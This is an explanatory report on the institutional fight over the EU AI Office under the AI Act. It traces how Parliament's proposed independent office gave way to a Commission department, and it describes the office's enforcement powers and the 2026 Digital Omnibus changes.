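# The fight over a strong, independent EU AI Office under the AI Act

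## Two plans for enforcing the AI Act: national authorities or a European office

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. The Act sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risks. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or grade exams, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and synthetic images are subject to lighter disclosure rules.

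Under the AI Act, an AI system is a finished product or service that uses AI. The Act deals separately with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. During the 2023 negotiations, most people called them foundation models. A single model may be used in thousands of products across all 27 member states, so deciding who should supervise its developer is harder than deciding who should inspect any one product.

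National authorities and the Commission share enforcement, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes as a hybrid. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models through the AI Office, which is part of its digital policy department, DG CNECT. The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have made the AI Office an independent EU body, while the Council wanted enforcement to stay mainly national.

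### How the EU makes a law, and what makes a body independent

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each amend the proposal, and both must approve it before it can become law. In Parliament, a rapporteur leads the work on a draft law, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. The AI Act had two co-rapporteurs because two committees handled it together. The Council's opening position is called its general approach. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they meet the Commission in closed negotiations, called trilogues, to agree on one text. The AI Act trilogues began on 14 June 2023, the day Parliament voted on its position.

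An independent EU body has legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It normally has its own budget, management board and director, and the Commission cannot simply tell it what to do. A Commission department has none of this. Its head answers to a commissioner, and any decision that binds a company is legally the Commission's. A department can start work with existing staff and offices, whereas a new body has to build its own administration, which takes time and money. Such a body's independence also depends on who controls its board.

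In early 2024, after negotiators had placed the AI Office inside the Commission, the French economy ministry described it as "a service and not an agency", according to Agence Europe's *Member States give green light to political agreement with European Parliament*. The ministry also said France intended to be closely involved in the office's work.

### National enforcement in the proposals of 2021 and 2022

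The Commission's 2021 proposal, reprinted beside Parliament's amendments in European Parliament (2024), treated AI much as EU law treats other products. AI systems would come under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which national authorities check products and can order fixes, withdrawals or fines. Each member state would name one or more authorities for the Act and choose one of them as its national supervisory authority. These authorities would have full access to the data a company had used to train and test its system, and to the source code where they needed it to judge compliance. Each member state would lay down its own rules on fines, which could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover.

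At EU level, the Commission proposed only a committee, the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Its members would be the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Board would advise and assist the Commission, which would chair it, call its meetings and prepare its agenda. The Board could adopt its rules of procedure only with the Commission's consent.

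The proposal left enforcement mainly to national authorities, but it gave the Commission one significant power, to settle disputes over their orders against AI systems. If a member state objected to another's order, or if the Commission thought the order contrary to EU law, the Commission would rule on it within nine months. If it found the order justified, every member state would have to take the system off its market.

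The Council's general approach, adopted in December 2022, kept national market surveillance and the name of the Board but changed who was in charge. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) found that the Council had rewritten all the substantive provisions on the Board to strengthen the member states. Each state would send one representative, and the European Data Protection Supervisor would only observe. Waem and Demircan, both lawyers, saw the new Board as little more than a place for governments to consult one another. On this point the Council was moving away from both the Commission's position and the idea of a new European office.

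The Commission gave modest reasons for national enforcement. It stated in the preamble to its proposal that member states "hold a key role" in applying and enforcing the Act, and it justified a single lead authority per country by efficiency and the need for an official point of contact. The structure of the proposal arguably provides a better argument. Much high-risk AI is built into medical devices, machinery or banking services, which specialised authorities already supervise, and a European body would have had to duplicate their knowledge or depend on it. For AI used by police, immigration and asylum services, the Commission proposed that member states choose between their data protection authorities and the national bodies that already supervise those services.

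The main argument against the national plan starts from a worry all three institutions shared, that differing national rules would fragment the single market. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets their texts side by side, and each has nearly the same paragraph on this danger. A common rulebook removes the differences in the rules, but 27 sets of authorities can still apply them with different vigour and expertise.

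The EU had experience of both models. The Commission handles competition cases that cross certain thresholds, while national authorities do nearly all the enforcement of data protection law. Waem and Demircan argued that member states find it harder to enforce the law on more complex subjects, and they wanted enforcement of the AI Act to be more centralised than that of data protection law. They were mainly concerned with legal certainty for companies, so their case for a European office was narrower than the one its supporters in Parliament made.

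### The office in Parliament's text

Parliament's co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, came up with the idea of an AI Office. In November 2022 they circulated amendments that would replace the Board with an office that had its own legal personality, funding and staff. In that first version, when national authorities seriously disagreed over which of them should handle a case, the office would have to issue a binding decision within three months, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*.

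That power did not last. After a long negotiating session among MEPs in February 2023, the co-rapporteurs circulated a new draft that cut the office's role considerably, possibly to meet concerns about a lack of resources (Bertuzzi, *AI Act*, 2023). The final text made the office a "mediator" when authorities disagreed. Parliament adopted that text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote covered the whole Act, so it does not show how many MEPs cared about the office.

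Articles 56 to 58a described the office as an independent EU body with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. It would be accountable to Parliament and the Council, subject to the EU's rules on public access to documents, and made up of three parts.

The management board would make strategic decisions, adopt the budget, and appoint or remove the executive director. Each national supervisory authority would have one seat and one vote. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its Fundamental Rights Agency would have seats but no votes. The voting members would elect a chair from their own ranks for a four-year term.

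The executive director ran the secretariat and represented the office abroad. The director answered to the management board but would otherwise "neither seek nor take instructions" from any government or other body. Parliament and the Council could summon the director to report.

The advisory forum let outsiders give opinions but gave them no say in decisions. Its members were to come from industry, start-ups, small businesses, trade unions, employers, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Europe's three standards organisations had permanent seats. The forum was to meet at least four times a year.

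This design made the office independent of the Commission but not of the national authorities, which held every vote on the board that set its budget and chose its director. Parliament acknowledged this in the preamble, which said that member states should provide the "strategic direction and control" of the office. But Parliament also wanted each national supervisory authority to work free of instructions from its own government. If that had held in practice, 27 independent regulators would have governed the office. Otherwise, governments could have steered the office through their regulators, and Parliament's plan would have been closer to the Council's than the words "independent body" suggest.

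Unlike any version of the Board, the office had a list of tasks for foundation models. Under Article 56b, it would monitor these models and meet regularly with their developers to discuss compliance and good practice in self-governance. National authorities could attend those meetings and contribute. The office would also issue guidelines on when training a foundation model counts as a "large training run" and keep a record of known large training runs. Every year, it would report on the development and spread of foundation models, with policy options for dealing with the risks. Under Article 58a, it would also work with measurement authorities on ways to test AI systems, particularly foundation models.

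This was far-sighted for mid-2023. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for such models, and a public body that tracked large training runs would have given European regulators information they lacked. But the list gave the office no right to demand documents from a developer or to test a model without the developer's consent. The office could record the training runs it knew about, but it would have learned of many only if the companies chose to disclose them.

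### Could this office order or fine anyone?

Articles 65 to 71 of Parliament's text gave national authorities the power to issue orders to companies and to fine them. The Commission remained the arbiter when authorities disagreed about an order.

| Step | Who acts | The office's part |
|---|---|---|
| Order a fix, withdrawal or recall of a system that breaks the rules (Art. 65) | National authority | Receives notice of cross-border cases and provisional bans |
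| Rule on a disputed national order (Art. 66) | Commission | Receives notice of the withdrawals that follow |
| Investigate a large cross-border case (Art. 66a) | National authorities | Coordinates |
| Order measures against a system that follows the rules but is still a serious risk (Art. 67) | National authority | Has a say in whether the order is justified |
| Act on formal faults, such as missing documents (Art. 68) | National authority | Receives notice of faults that persist |
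| Impose fines (Art. 71) | National authorities, under national rules | Contributes to guidelines and receives yearly reports |

Articles 69 and 70, on voluntary codes of conduct and on confidentiality, add nothing to its powers over companies.

The office would have come closest to handling cases in joint investigations. These were meant for suspected infringements that were widespread across the Union or likely to affect at least 45 million people, roughly a tenth of the EU's population, in more than one member state. A national authority would inform the office and could ask its counterparts to investigate together. The office would coordinate, but the European Parliament's text kept all powers of investigation with the national authorities.

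Article 67, which covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, is inconsistent about who makes the final decision. After a national authority ordered measures against such a system, the Commission was to evaluate the order, but "the AI Office shall decide" whether it was justified. The next paragraph refers to the Commission communicating "its decision". Bertuzzi had already noticed that the February draft had the office settle disputes over compliant systems and the Commission settle those over non-compliant ones, and attributed the inconsistency to political bargaining. Even if the office had the final decision, it would have been ruling on another authority's order and could not have issued one to a company itself.

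Developers of foundation models would have faced fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, also imposed by national authorities. In cases that involved several countries, Parliament gave the lead to the authority of the member state "where the infringement took place". That rule works for a faulty product sold in one country, but it doesn't clearly identify a lead authority for a model offered in all 27 member states at once. The co-rapporteurs had given up the office's power to settle disputes over which authority should lead.

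Waem and Demircan noted at the time that none of the three institutions was trying to have the Act enforced at EU level. They were right about the power to punish, so the 2023 dispute looks less like a contest between a European regulator and 27 national ones. Parliament seems to have known that its office might prove too weak. Two years after the Act began to apply, the Commission was to assess whether the office had sufficient powers and whether to "upgrade" them, and the preamble suggested that a full AI agency might be created if the office fell short.

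### Supporters, and the argument about money

Tudorache, the co-rapporteur, argued for a European role because no member state alone could properly handle such large and powerful companies. In May 2023 Tudorache also explained that Parliament had modelled its fines on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two recent laws on online platforms, as reported in Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. Under those laws the Commission itself can fine the largest platforms. Parliament's text borrowed the approach to sanctions but left the fining to national authorities, so Tudorache's argument supports a stronger office than the one Parliament voted for. In the same report, Benifei stressed a large majority in plenary, which would give the negotiators a clear mandate. That strategy included a text that many groups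 could accept, and they could probably accept a modest office more easily.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European People's Party, the main centre-right group, wanted central enforcement with real capacity. In a later opinion piece for European Business Review, Voss called the transfer of enforcement powers to the Commission, with expertise concentrated in a strong AI Office, a key element of the December 2023 deal. Voss was defending the office inside the Commission, but complained that it was not yet able to do its job.

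In a 2024 interview with Sickinghe, in *AI Act in progress*, Kai Zenner, Voss's head of office and digital policy adviser, called the Act's governance overly complex. He regretted that the negotiators could not agree on a one-stop shop, in which a company deals with a single authority for the whole EU. He also warned that a lack of experts and money could make the Act fail.

Kim van Sparrentak, shadow rapporteur for the Greens/EFA group in the internal market committee, called the Act's adoption a historic milestone. Her group then claimed credit for gains including bans on monitoring the emotions of students and employees, compulsory assessments of the impact on fundamental rights, and environmental obligations. These gains concern what the law forbids and requires, not who enforces it.

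Outside Parliament, different kinds of organisations supported the office. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) backed the central office, its monitoring role, and permanent groups in which developers and other interested parties would discuss foundation models. DIGITAL SME, the association of small digital firms, went further in *The case for an EU AI Agency*. It argued that AI is too opaque and moves too fast for scattered authorities, and that a body of experts from the member states should issue binding decisions on technical standards and on sandboxes, the supervised settings in which companies try out new systems. It also hoped the body would help small firms find funding.

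Resistance to a separate AI agency was mostly about money. Conservative MEPs had objected on budgetary grounds before the co-rapporteurs made their proposal, and member states had pushed back as well, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*. A separate body needs administrators as well as specialists, and Parliament's text required "adequate" funding and staff for the office without specifying how much of either. DIGITAL SME acknowledged the budgetary concerns but answered that the EU had created new bodies for new technologies before, for atomic energy and for cybersecurity. Those precedents show that the EU can create such a body, but not what an AI agency would cost or whether the same money would buy more expertise at the national authorities. The objection was only to paying for a new agency, so an MEP could share it and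 still want the Commission to enforce the Act.

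## How the office became part of the Commission

Governance was one of three disputes still open when negotiators met for the trilogue of 24 October 2023. Fleming-Jones reports in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* that Tudorache named the other two as foundation models and the exemptions that governments wanted for their police. The following month Tudorache told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the talks on governance were "less heated", but that enforcement could not be "just at the national level", particularly for large platforms.

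A dispute over foundation models nearly ended the negotiations. At a meeting in November, France and Germany asked the other negotiators to drop the planned rules on these models, and Parliament's team reportedly left early. The two governments feared the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral, a French start-up. Zenner told the IAPP that on that day he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at best. A few days later he thought they were about even.

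Italy then joined France and Germany, and on 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Under their plan, developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets on their models, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. They also proposed a European body to take charge of AI governance and draw up guidelines. They were therefore resisting binding rules rather than a European institution as such, but without those rules a European office would have had little to enforce, whatever its legal form.

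IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023) describes a compromise on governance that was under discussion by 21 November. An AI Office would oversee enforcement while the member states carried out its tasks, and an AI Board would keep the law's application consistent. The office would therefore have depended on national authorities for nearly all its work. Benifei suggested leaving some details of governance out of the Act and letting the office help work them out later. The Council presidency had a different plan within a week.

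### The presidency's note of 28 November

Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, negotiated for the member states. It needed a new mandate for the trilogue of 6 December, so on 28 November it sent their ambassadors note 16097/23, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

The presidency argued that if governments accepted the rules on general-purpose AI models (the term that was replacing "foundation models"), they would also need "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". National market surveillance would continue for AI systems. The AI Board would keep the composition that the Council had chosen in 2022 and gain several tasks, such as giving opinions on experts' warnings about particular models. The AI Office would be added, "hosted within the Commission". The only reason the presidency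 gave for putting it there was that this would ensure "the most effective use of resources", and it did not discuss an independent body.

The draft articles attached to the note went further. They left the name unsettled, using "[Commission/AI Office]" almost throughout. The preamble stated that the Commission had already established the office by its own decision, with the date left blank. Parliament and the Council would therefore refer to an office that the Commission had created and could rearrange, rather than create one themselves. Power over the developers of general-purpose models would belong exclusively to the Commission, which would entrust the work to the office "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission".

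The presidency kept the advisory forum from Parliament's proposed office, but the AI Board would now choose its members. It dropped the management board and the executive director. Parliament had wanted a director who would "neither seek nor take instructions", and the presidency used the same words for the members of a new scientific panel, who would advise the office but make no decisions.

In exchange, Parliament was offered much stronger European enforcement than it had asked for. The Commission would be able to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. Parliament's own text had given its office none of these powers. MEPs who cared more about enforcement than about the office's legal form had good reason to accept.

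### From the December deal to the adopted Act

The negotiators reached a deal after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe. The Commission dates the deal to 8 December 2023, while the reference site europeansources.info gives 9 December. The presidency's plan for the office's legal form prevailed, so the Commission would enforce the rules on general-purpose models through an office of its own.

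The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. In the weeks before, France and Germany had pressed for lighter duties on the most powerful systems, to protect their national champions. France agreed to the text after it secured regular updates to the threshold for systemic risk and a passage on business secrets. None of the late demands that Agence Europe reported concerned the office's legal form.

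The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, three weeks before Parliament approved the Act. The Commission said the matter was urgent because preparations for the new law had to start as soon as possible. The Decision made the office part of DG CNECT and subject to that department's annual management plan. The office's officials would come from DG CNECT's existing staff. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, would pay for other staff and for operations. A footnote adds that, despite its full name, the office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules. Those rules use the term for structures that the Commission sets up, alone or with other institutions, for tasks that cut across departments.

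The adopted Act makes the office even less separate, because it legally treats the office as an activity of the Commission rather than a body. Article 3(47), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* reproduces, defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to oversee AI systems, general-purpose models and AI governance. Under the same article, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission.

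The drafters replaced "AI Board" with "AI Office" in many chapters, some of them after the political agreement, according to a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the definition in Article 3(47), each replacement moved a task from a committee of member states to the Commission. The commentary concludes that governments, which sit on the Board but not in the office, gave up many of their responsibilities "probably without realizing", though what they realised is guesswork.

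### The two offices compared

| | Parliament's AI Office (June 2023) | The Commission's AI Office (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | The management board, on which only national authorities vote | The Commission, as for its other managers |
| Who may give instructions? | Nobody, though the board makes the strategic decisions | DG CNECT's director-general and the responsible commissioner |
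| Who sets the budget? | The management board adopts it | The Commission, from DG CNECT's staff and the Digital Europe Programme |
| Who signs decisions? | The office signs its own opinions; national authorities sign orders and fines | The Commission |
| To whom does it answer? | Parliament and the Council | The Commission, which answers to Parliament |

Independence would have given the office only limited extra control over its money. An independent body's board decides how to spend its budget, but most of the income usually comes from the EU budget, which Parliament and the Council approve every year. Neither an independent office nor one inside the Commission could have paid for a large expansion without their approval.

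The two designs differ more in accountability. Parliament and the Council could have summoned the director of the office Parliament proposed to report to them. MEPs can question the commissioner in charge of the Commission's office, but their strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission, which is too drastic for a dispute over one department.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the AI Office issues no binding decisions of its own but helps the Commission prepare them. The 2026 amendments refer to the AI Office adopting decisions and imposing fines in cases involving some AI systems, but they did not change the definition of the AI Office in Article 3(47), so these are still legally the Commission's decisions.

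### The case for an office inside the Commission

Novelli and colleagues set out three possible designs: a Commission department, an agency at arm's length, or a department that works closely with one or more agencies. They expected the third to be the most robust, and they classified the AI Office as mainly a department.

A Commission department could start work sooner than a new agency. The Commission created the office with a decision of a few pages, while an agency would first have had to build its own administration. Speed was a good reason to start the office inside the Commission but a weaker reason to keep it there, because the Commission could have handed the work to an agency some years later.

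Existing staff were an advantage for the same reason, although the Commission had few to spare. It planned to redeploy officials "in the light of budgetary constraints". Novelli and colleagues noticed that the Act required adequate money and staff for national authorities but not for the AI Office, a requirement lawmakers added only in 2026. An agency might not have had more money, but it would have had its own line in the EU budget, where outsiders could spot a shortage more easily than in the budget of a large department.

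DG CNECT also had experience enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms. Some of the companies behind those platforms also develop general-purpose models, so one department can deal with the same company under both laws. The Decision requires the office to work on model testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which studies platforms' algorithms for the Commission. The presidency had similar efficiencies in mind when its draft mentioned "synergies" with existing EU enforcement. The experience carries over only in part, because investigating how a platform deals with illegal posts takes different skills from measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

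EU case law also limited how powerful an agency could be. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. Deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, and whether its developer must withdraw it, takes a lot of judgement. If an agency had made such decisions, a company it fined could have argued that the agency lacked the legal power to make them.

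The limit is not absolute. In 2014 the Court upheld the power of the EU's securities markets authority to restrict short selling in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions for using it. Lawmakers could have tried something similar for AI, or let an agency investigate while the Commission signed the final decision. The presidency did not raise the issue in its note, so it is hard to tell how much it mattered to the negotiators. The limit would hardly have affected the office in Parliament's text, which had almost no binding powers. It is a much stronger objection to an independent office with the powers the Commission now has.

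### The case for independence

Agence Europe reported that the French economy ministry expected France to be closely involved in the office's work because its legal form made it "a service and not an agency". At the time, France was trying to protect its own AI companies from strict rules. France also announced that it would like to host the office.

Pressure can also come from outside Europe. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and most of the leading developers of general-purpose models are American. Commissioners who have to approve a fine against one of them may also be trying to avoid a US tariff on European cars. An agency with a single task would not have to weigh the fine against the tariff.

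Defenders of the Commission can answer that the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and that the Court of Justice can review its fines. These rules do protect a company that the Commission treats unfairly. They do much less when the Commission quietly decides not to open a case, and political pressure seems most likely to work on that decision.

An agency would also have been open to political influence. National authorities would have held every vote on the management board of the office Parliament proposed, so France could have been closely involved there too, through its regulator. Novelli and colleagues also cite research showing that most EU agencies keep strong ties to their "parent" department in the Commission. Legal personality would have made interference more visible and probably harder, but would not have ended it.

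The other main objection is that one department both promotes AI and polices it. Under the Decision, the office investigates possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024) presents this as part of a wider Commission effort to foster AI while protecting the public interest. Novelli and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system that handles sensitive personal data, where the tension could lead the AI Office to stress the system's value as an innovation while the EU's data protection board might insist on strict privacy rules.

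The Commission regards promotion and protection as a "twin objective", with some justification. Officials who work with start-ups and researchers learn how the technology is changing, and a regulator without such contacts may write rules that nobody can follow. The Commission can also assign the two jobs to different units, but those units still share a director-general, who has to weigh both sides when a launch that Europe wants conflicts with a safety concern. Moving enforcement alone to an agency would have separated the jobs more cleanly, but the enforcers would have lost some of that contact with developers.

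Novelli and colleagues raise a further problem that has had less attention. Companies and citizens can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, but they may not be able to see what the office contributed to them. Novelli and colleagues therefore want the Commission to document and disclose the office's advice, which it could do without changing the office's legal form.

### The reviews of 2028, 2029 and 2031

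Parliament did not get its independent office, but the Act requires later reviews. Under Article 112(5), the Commission must evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has sufficient powers and whether to "upgrade" it and increase its resources. Parliament's text had required much the same for its own office. The 2028 clause does not mention an agency, but the European Commission's *Article 112* also requires the Commission to assess "the possible need for a Union agency" by 2 August 2029. By 2 August 2031, the Commission must report on enforcement again and, where appropriate, propose changes to how enforcement is structured.

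The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, left all of this in place. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changes Articles 111 and 113 but not Article 112. But it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and those for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, the day the first review is due. By then the Commission will have two years of evidence on general-purpose models, but very little on how well its office and the national authorities work together on high-risk systems.

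The Commission will also judge its own department. It must take into account the findings of Parliament, the Council and the AI Board, but it writes the report and decides whether to propose a change. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, so Parliament and the Council could not create an agency on their own. Under the Act, the Commission must publish the 2029 report, but it only has to send the 2028 report to Parliament and the Council.

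Calls for a separate agency seem to have been rare in 2025 and 2026. The Omnibus negotiations were an obvious occasion to reopen the question, but lawmakers gave the existing office more work and a claim to adequate resources. Others have focused on expertise and access to technology. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, discusses the need for robust public institutions but treats guaranteed access to the most capable AI systems as the central problem. In November 2026 the Commission's own science and ethics advisers, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of "the companies and non-European actors" that develop it. An office inside the Commission could provide that independence from developers if it had enough experts and equipment of its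 own.

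## What the AI Office can do, and what stays with member states

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models and require them to hand over documents, acting through its AI Office. The office that Parliament proposed in 2023 would have had neither power. The Act's rules had applied to these developers since August 2025, but lawmakers delayed enforcement by a year. National authorities still supervise most AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI changed the division of responsibilities between them and the AI Office less than a week before enforcement began.

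### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Every developer must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models capable enough to be classed as posing systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Article 88 makes the Commission the only enforcer of these rules. Its powers come from four other articles, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists.

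| Step | Article | Who acts under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Commission |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board |
| Demand access to the model, including its source code | 92 | Commission |
| Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | Commission |
| Fine the developer | 101 | Commission |

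The Commission can request information without suspecting a breach. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The measures in Article 93 are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while €15 million is the maximum for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

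The AI Office evaluates models in its own name and can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before the Commission takes a formal step. The Commission's college of commissioners, one from each member state, makes the binding decisions. The college can delegate routine steps, such as information requests, to one commissioner or a senior official. It adopts fines collectively in competition cases and will probably do the same under Article 101 of the AI Act. The commissioners could therefore leave a model on the market even if the office's specialists concluded that it was too dangerous to sell.

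### Article 75 in the 2024 Act

The 2024 Act generally left market surveillance of AI systems to national authorities. Article 75 made an exception when the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, as with a developer's own chatbot. The AI Office could monitor and supervise such systems with all the powers of a market surveillance authority.

This left two gaps. The Act did not make the office's role exclusive, so the office and a national authority could both have investigated the same chatbot. It also gave the office powers taken from a law written for national authorities, without explaining how a Commission department would carry out an inspection or set a fine.

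Article 75 also covers systems that one company builds on another's model. If a national authority cannot finish investigating such a system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Omnibus did not change this arrangement.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed Article 75

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to make its competence exclusive and to extend it to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Services Act uses those terms only for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

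The preamble to the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), justifies centralisation on grounds of coherence and the reach of these systems. The argument is persuasive for a chatbot built on the developer's own model, because when it gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the model, the product around it or both, and two supervisors could each blame the part the other oversees.

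The argument is less persuasive for platforms, whose AI may run on another company's model. For them, the Commission relied mainly on its existing supervision under the Digital Services Act. But the preamble allows officials to use information gathered under either law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which removes part of the advantage of having a single supervisor.

The Commission had wanted to settle the details of the office's powers later, in its own rules, but governments wrote them into the law. Cyprus, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2026, produced two compromise texts, and the Council scheduled the second for discussion on 18 February. The main change, described in Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, was that the second text allowed the office to open proceedings whenever it had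 a reasonable suspicion of a breach, while the first had required it to.

The final law kept action optional, and on this point governments made the Commission's office freer but also easier to restrain quietly. A regulator with limited staff needs to choose its cases, and a strict duty might have filled its time with minor ones. But a duty would also have made it harder to press the office to leave a company alone, and given complainants a firmer basis for going to court if the office did nothing.

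Parliament adopted its own amendments on 26 March, published as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached agreement on 7 May, less than three months before the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have applied, on 2 August. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026) dates the office's new powers over AI systems to 2 August.

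### The final rule and its exceptions

Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that use a general-purpose model from the same provider or from another provider in the same corporate group. It is also the sole supervisor of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

National authorities keep the following systems, even when the model and the system come from the same group:

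- AI related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and machinery;
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as the safety components of electricity and water networks;
- AI that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, insofar as it falls under Article 74(6), the Act's rule on financial supervisors;
- AI for the administration of justice.

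These exceptions apply only to the first group. Article 75 lists none for AI in very large platforms and search engines.

The exception for police, border authorities and banks is hard to interpret. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says it covers systems that these bodies use. The regulation refers to systems "provided by" them. That is much narrower, since few police forces build an AI system on a general-purpose model of their own. The reference to Article 74(6) is also confusing, because that paragraph concerns only financial institutions. If the literal reading is right, the AI Office supervises a developer that sells the police an assistant running on the developer's own model, while national authorities supervise how the police use it.

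The office has exclusive competence over providers. This extends to deployers, the organisations that use a system, only when they belong to the provider's group. National authorities therefore still supervise how a hospital, school or employer uses a developer's chatbot.

The Omnibus also gave the office stronger powers over AI systems than the Commission has over models. Its inspectors may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a national court's authorisation where national law requires it. The office can accept binding commitments from companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that do not cooperate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

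Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not provide for inspections of premises or daily penalties. But the office may use what it learns about a system for any purpose under the AI Act, so documents from an inspection of a chatbot could probably support a case about the model inside it. The inspection power is also limited by geography, because most leading developers do their research in the United States.

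### What governments and data protection authorities obtained

Twenty-one governments commented in writing on the second compromise, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Judging by the areas they kept, they resisted centralisation most in product safety, infrastructure, finance, policing and the courts, where specialised national bodies already operate or national sovereignty is most sensitive.

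Member states also obtained a say in cases they had given up. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the office supervises can send the office a reasoned request to act. The office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. It must tell national authorities before it inspects a company in their country or bans a system from their market. When an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, a national authority must assist.

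The right to an explanation partly makes up for the lost duty to open proceedings. The office can still refuse to investigate, but will find it harder to do so without giving reasons, at least to governments. The Omnibus gives ordinary complainants no such deadline.

Data protection authorities raised different concerns in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, supported simpler rules but did not want the AI Office to encroach on the Supervisor's oversight of AI in EU institutions. They also wanted data protection authorities to take part in the office's new sandbox for testing AI products.

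They got most of this. The preamble leaves AI in EU institutions to the Supervisor, although the list of exceptions in Article 75 does not mention this. The Commission must set detailed sandbox rules that cover the role of data protection authorities. Lawmakers also changed the Act so that bodies that protect fundamental rights request a company's documents from the market surveillance authority, which must pass them on without undue delay. These bodies keep their independence and any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

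### Member states were late to name their authorities

Many of the governments that defended national supervision had not yet organised it. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities and choose one as a single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to a briefing from Parliament's research service that 高 cites.

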